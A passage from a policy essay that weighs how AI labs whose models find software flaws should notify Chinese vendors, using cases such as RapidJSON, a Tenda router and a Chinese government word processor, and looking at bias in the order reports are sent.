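The strength of this reply depends on whether people install the patch. Xiaomi can push an update to its phones, so a report could protect most of their owners within weeks. Someone who never updates their router gets nothing from the report but still bears the extra risk from the ministry's head start.

### Notify on conditions

A lab could try to keep the benefit of the patch while reducing what the Chinese state gains from early notice. Microsoft did something similar in 2025, when it stopped sending working demonstrations of attacks to security firms in countries with reporting laws like China's.

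One condition for notifying the vendor could be that the lab has a patch ready. Suppose a lab spends three weeks writing and testing a fix before it contacts the vendor, and the vendor then needs ten days to check and release it. If the vendor informs the ministry on the second day, the ministry knows about the flaw eight days before the patch is released. If the vendor had used a full 90-day deadline, the ministry would have known 88 days before. The drawback is that somebody else could find the flaw during the three weeks when the vendor doesn't know about it.

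This works for open-source code, which the lab can read and change, but it would rarely work for Tenda's private firmware. There the lab might offer a workaround, such as turning off the router's remote management over the internet.

The lab could also tell every affected vendor in the same hour, so that no Chinese company, and therefore no Chinese ministry, hears about a flaw before the Western companies that use the same code. Anthropic already does a version of this for flaws that recur across many projects, aiming to give every maintainer "the information and support they need" before it publishes. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, wants far more coordination than one lab could provide. The abstract of her article, in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for a national and international effort that includes governments,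 vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams.

A reciprocal rule would be much harder to apply than either of these, though it sounds fairer. American labs would report flaws to Chinese vendors only while Chinese finders reported flaws to American ones. But Tenda has no control over what the security company Qihoo 360 tells Microsoft, so a lab that stopped reporting to Tenda would be punishing its customers for the suspected conduct of an unrelated company. The lab also couldn't check whether Chinese finders were reporting what they found. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said in June that its AI tool had flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities, and notes that nobody can verify his claims without independent tests.

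Critics could say that any condition amounts to a refusal. A Chinese vendor can't promise to keep a flaw from its government, so a lab that insists on secrecy will never send the report. The best answer is to use only conditions that the lab can meet itself, by writing a patch and choosing when to send the report. Every vendor then gets a report, though some get it later. This seems workable for a few dozen flaws. For thousands, it would take a lot of staff time, and writing a patch for one vendor would leave less time for reports to others.

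### Decide by who uses the product

The US government's own review leans this way, since it first considers where and how widely people use a product.

One argument for notifying vendors in rival states is that a vendor's nationality is a poor guide to who a flaw will hurt. In a London office, a flaw in a Hikvision camera threatens the same people as a flaw in a Swedish camera. In ChinaTalk, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, makes a related argument about import bans. Companies with Mythos-class models can test a Chinese product as thoroughly as an American one, so she thinks governments should focus more on the risks of particular products and less on national origin.

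But the lab still has to decide whose users count. For example, a Chinese operating system might have a million installations, with 680,000 in Chinese ministries and the army, 300,000 in Chinese hospitals, schools and small firms, and 20,000 in organisations in the United States and allied countries. A lab that counts only its own side would count 20,000 machines at risk. One that counts civilians everywhere would count at least 300,000, and would probably report the flaw. So two labs could both claim to decide by users and reach opposite decisions.

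Labs also lack the information to apply the rule well. Internet scans detect only machines that are reachable from outside, and software libraries are hard to trace once they are built into other companies' products. One reply is that a lab can roughly sort most products and should report whenever it is unsure, because mistakenly withholding a flaw in a common library could expose millions of people, which is worse than mistakenly helping a rival fix a single bug in a niche product. This default works well for shared code but less well for specialised Chinese software, where the lab may know almost nothing about the users.

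### Withhold flaws in a rival government's own systems

Healey expected the US government to keep flaws like those in TopSec's firewalls secret, but he was writing about intelligence agencies. The clearest statement from a company in favor of withholding flaws is from Qihoo 360's chief executive, who wanted vulnerabilities to stay in China. No American lab is publicly known to have said that American findings should stay in the United States.

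An American version of the argument might be that a lab has no duty to repair the logistics software of an army its own country may have to fight, since a patch would help that army's planners and almost nobody else. On this view, the lab's staff are also badly placed to judge such a case, because they don't know which systems matter in a war and nobody elected them. Reporting the flaw to the government would leave the decision to officials who have access to intelligence and who answer, however imperfectly, to Congress. This would partly address Rostoum's concern about companies acting as regulators.

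Withholding a flaw is very different, though, from passing it to an agency such as the NSA, which may exploit it. A lab that tells no one leaves the flaw open, but this does little by itself to help American agencies, since they can't exploit a flaw they don't know about. Anyone who takes the military argument seriously will therefore be drawn towards passing flaws on, which makes the lab a supplier of material for attacks.

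The main objection to withholding notice is the risk to civilians. Software that a government buys for its ministries may also run its pension offices, courts and public hospitals, and an exploit can leak from the agency that holds it, as the NSA's EternalBlue did. The objection is weakest for purely military systems, but a rule limited to those would apply to almost nothing, because a lab will hardly ever see the code of something like a missile battery.

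### Chinese complaints and the risk to the lab

Passing flaws to the NSA could also make a lab look like an arm of the American government, which is how many Chinese officials and companies already see the labs.

Chen Yixin, who heads the MSS, published an article on 13 September 2026 in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen's article named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure because they speed up vulnerability discovery and malware development. Chen also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". He didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Martin points out that Chen didn't mention China's own hacking. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Chinese officials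 privately feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon.

The Foreign Ministry objects to what American agencies do with such tools. On 27 August a spokesperson, Lin Jian, accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing for large-scale sabotage (Feng, *China rejects US cyber smear*, 2026). Lin was responding to an American announcement about seizing websites allegedly used by Chinese state hackers. He also urged the United States to abandon "double standards" and work with China to uphold international rules online (Global Times, *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, 2026).

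After Project Glasswing began, analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC wrote that Chinese vendors were "completely excluded" from it, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. They said that Chinese firms couldn't get details of the flaws or advice on fixing them, so hospitals, banks and energy companies in China would stay exposed for longer.

The analysts are right about access to the model. According to an article reposted on longform.social, Chinese organisations asked for Mythos and didn't get it. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the Pentagon has confirmed using it to find and patch flaws in American government systems. But the analysts overstate the effect on open-source software, whose patches are public. Chinese firms can still use those patches, but they lose the early warning and a strong tool for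 searching their own code.

Zhou Hongyi took the complaint furthest, warning of "one-sided transparency", in which the United States uses Mythos to scan Chinese systems while China stays blind. He said China needed an equivalent deterrent, as in the nuclear standoff. Zhou sells security tools, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. The nuclear comparison is also poor, because a country can reveal that it has warheads and still have them, but showing an adversary a particular zero-day gives the adversary the chance to patch it.

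Reporting every flaw to Tenda probably wouldn't change many minds in Beijing. Chen was making similar accusations before Mythos existed. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports Chen's claim that certain countries were suppressing China's cyber technology industry and blocking its international cooperation. Someone who favors withholding flaws could conclude that a lab gains nothing by reporting them, since Chinese officials will distrust the lab either way.

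That conclusion leaves out open-source maintainers in countries such as India, Brazil and Germany, who also have to decide whether to trust a lab's reports and run its suggested patches. Eoyang argues that a manufacturer that leaves a hole open to preserve its government's access will lose its customers' trust for good. A finder could easily lose trust the same way. Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the NSA, which already gives foreign maintainers some reason for doubt, and they would have much more if a lab were confirmed to have given the agency a flaw in a Chinese product. The agency would gain one flaw, which might stay usable for a few months, and the lab would face more suspicion over every later report.

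### Three cases

RapidJSON is a free library from the Chinese company Tencent that reads JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. NIST's *CVE-2024-38517 Detail* describes a flaw in it that could give an attacker extra privileges on a computer if the victim opened a specially made file. Positive Technologies, a Russian company under American sanctions, catalogued a closely related flaw in the library. Its entry, *PT-2024-5551*, lists Microsoft's Windows and three versions of Linux among the affected products.

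Suppose an American lab's model found one of three flaws today. The first is a similar flaw in RapidJSON, the second is in the private firmware of a Tenda router sold across Europe and Africa, and the third is in a word processor used almost only by Chinese government agencies.

| Rule | RapidJSON | Tenda router | Chinese agencies' word processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms for everyone | Report now | Report now | Report now |
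| Conditions | Report with a patch, and tell Microsoft and the Linux distributors in the same hour | Report with a workaround, and tell the phone companies that supply the router | Report, unless the lab insists on reciprocity |
| Who uses it | Report | Report, if European and African users count | Report only if Chinese civilians count |
| Withhold from the rival government | Report | Report | Withhold, or tell the lab's own government |

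All four rules lead to a report about RapidJSON and differ only on timing. The conditional approach has an advantage here because anyone can read the library's code, so the lab can write the patch itself and Microsoft can prepare an update before the details spread. That preparation matters because details can spread before a fix is adopted, as they could have with the 2024 flaw. The links in Tenable's *CVE-2024-38517* lead to a fix in a contributor's copy of the code, which the contributor then proposed to Tencent on a public page that an attacker could have read as easily as Tencent's engineers.

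The router case also produces broad agreement, but the result is less favorable for the router's owners. Suppose a million people own one and 300,000 eventually install the patch. Between the report and the patch, all million face an extra risk from Chinese agencies. Afterwards, 300,000 are safe, but the other 700,000 are still exposed, and any criminal can attack them once the lab publishes full details. For those owners, publication may well be more dangerous than the Chinese ministry's head start. The lab could reduce the harm by reporting promptly and holding back the technical details for longer. Anthropic's policy allows this when the affected products are unusually widespread or hard to patch, but it probably doesn't cover Tenda's private code.

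If the user test counted only American users, a lab might see little reason to report a flaw in the router, which is sold in France and Kenya. Few people would defend that position openly, and a lab with customers in both countries would be foolish to do so.

The word processor is the first case on which people really disagree. The usual worry about China's two-day rule mostly doesn't apply, because the Chinese government would be learning about a hole in its own computers and would want to close it. A patch or a carefully timed report therefore does little to limit what the state gains, which is a safer word processor. Whether an American lab should provide that depends on how much weight it gives to the clerks, pensioners and patients whose records pass through the software, compared with the intelligence the US government might collect.

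If the flaw is in RapidJSON or another shared library inside the word processor, the lab should report it, as in the first case. The dilemma remains if the flaw is in the agencies' own code, but such cases will probably be rare for now. They are more likely to arise at OpenAI, whose policy covers private code, than at Anthropic, but OpenAI's staff would still need a copy of software that its maker sells mainly to Chinese ministries.

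### How the order of reports can favour one side

A lab with thousands of confirmed flaws has to report some of them first, and the order it chooses can matter more than its stated position on rival vendors. It may intend to notify every vendor but never get to the Chinese ones.

Anthropic's published criteria don't mention countries. Its programme covers "widely used" open-source software, and its teams put critical and high-severity flaws first and consider how many reports a maintainer already has. These criteria are sensible, but each depends on information that is easier to get about Western products. For example, a lab that measured use by activity on GitHub would underestimate the use of projects hosted mainly on Gitee, a Chinese counterpart.

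Suppose a lab confirms 120 flaws a month but has the staff to report only 100. Of the 120, 100 are in products used mostly in Western countries and 20 are in products used mostly in China. The lab knows much more about the Western users, so every Western product has more known users than any of the Chinese ones.

| Order of reporting | Western-used flaws reported in a year | Chinese-used flaws reported in a year |
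|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 1,000 of 1,200 | 200 of 240 |
| Most known users first | 1,200 of 1,200 | 0 of 240 |
| Most known users first, with 10 places a month kept for Chinese-used products | 1,080 of 1,200 | 120 of 240 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a lab could report every Western flaw and no Chinese one without anyone deciding to withhold anything. An outsider who read the lab's rule would find no mention of nationality.

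Better data wouldn't necessarily remove the tilt. A lab might reasonably rank flaws by how many people a report would protect. In the first week after August's PHP flaw became public, the share of services patched was over six times as high in the United States as in China. If that gap were typical, a report about a product with a million American users would protect at least six times as many people in its first week as one about a product with a million Chinese users. The lab would therefore rank the Chinese product lower, and that product's users would wait longer because others in China had been slow to patch.

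There is no public evidence that any lab's queue disadvantages Chinese products in this way. Anthropic has revealed a flaw in DHIS2, a health information system used by governments across Africa and Asia, so its searches aren't limited to software for rich countries. But the company doesn't publish waiting times by the location of the vendor or its users.

Private sharing schemes also limit who learns of a flaw before the public fix. In June 2026 the security company Chainguard launched Athena, a coalition whose members include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, reports that members submit unpublished flaws, many found through Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The submitter chooses who sees each flaw and how long the embargo lasts, and members can get patched versions of the software. A company outside the coalition that uses the same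 library may have to wait for the public fix.

Access to the models follows the same pattern. Anthropic's expanded programme includes Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. *Policy Pulse* notes that OpenAI and Google also use private vetting to decide who gets their most capable hacking models, with no licence or law to guide them, and that Google says it works with more than 650 partners. Each of those organisations can search its own products first. In April, Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, satirised this kind of arrangement by imagining Anthropic deciding whom Mythos will protect first based on how much they pay and an internal "values-alignment score". A company that chooses its partners privately can't easily show outsiders how it chose them.

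Some favouritism is hard to object to, since a lab knows its own customers, can reach them quickly and has promised them a service. A German lab, for example, would probably help German hospitals first. But if a lab never gets round to reporting the flaws it ranks lower, it is in effect withholding them, whatever its stated policy.

Publishing the ranking rule would help only a little, since a rule can be neutrally worded and still leave products used in China at the bottom. A maximum waiting time would do more. If a lab promised to report every confirmed high-severity flaw within, say, 60 days, even the lowest-ranked vendor would hear by then. A lab that couldn't keep the promise would have to hire more people to check and send reports, or stop searching for new flaws until it had cleared its backlog.
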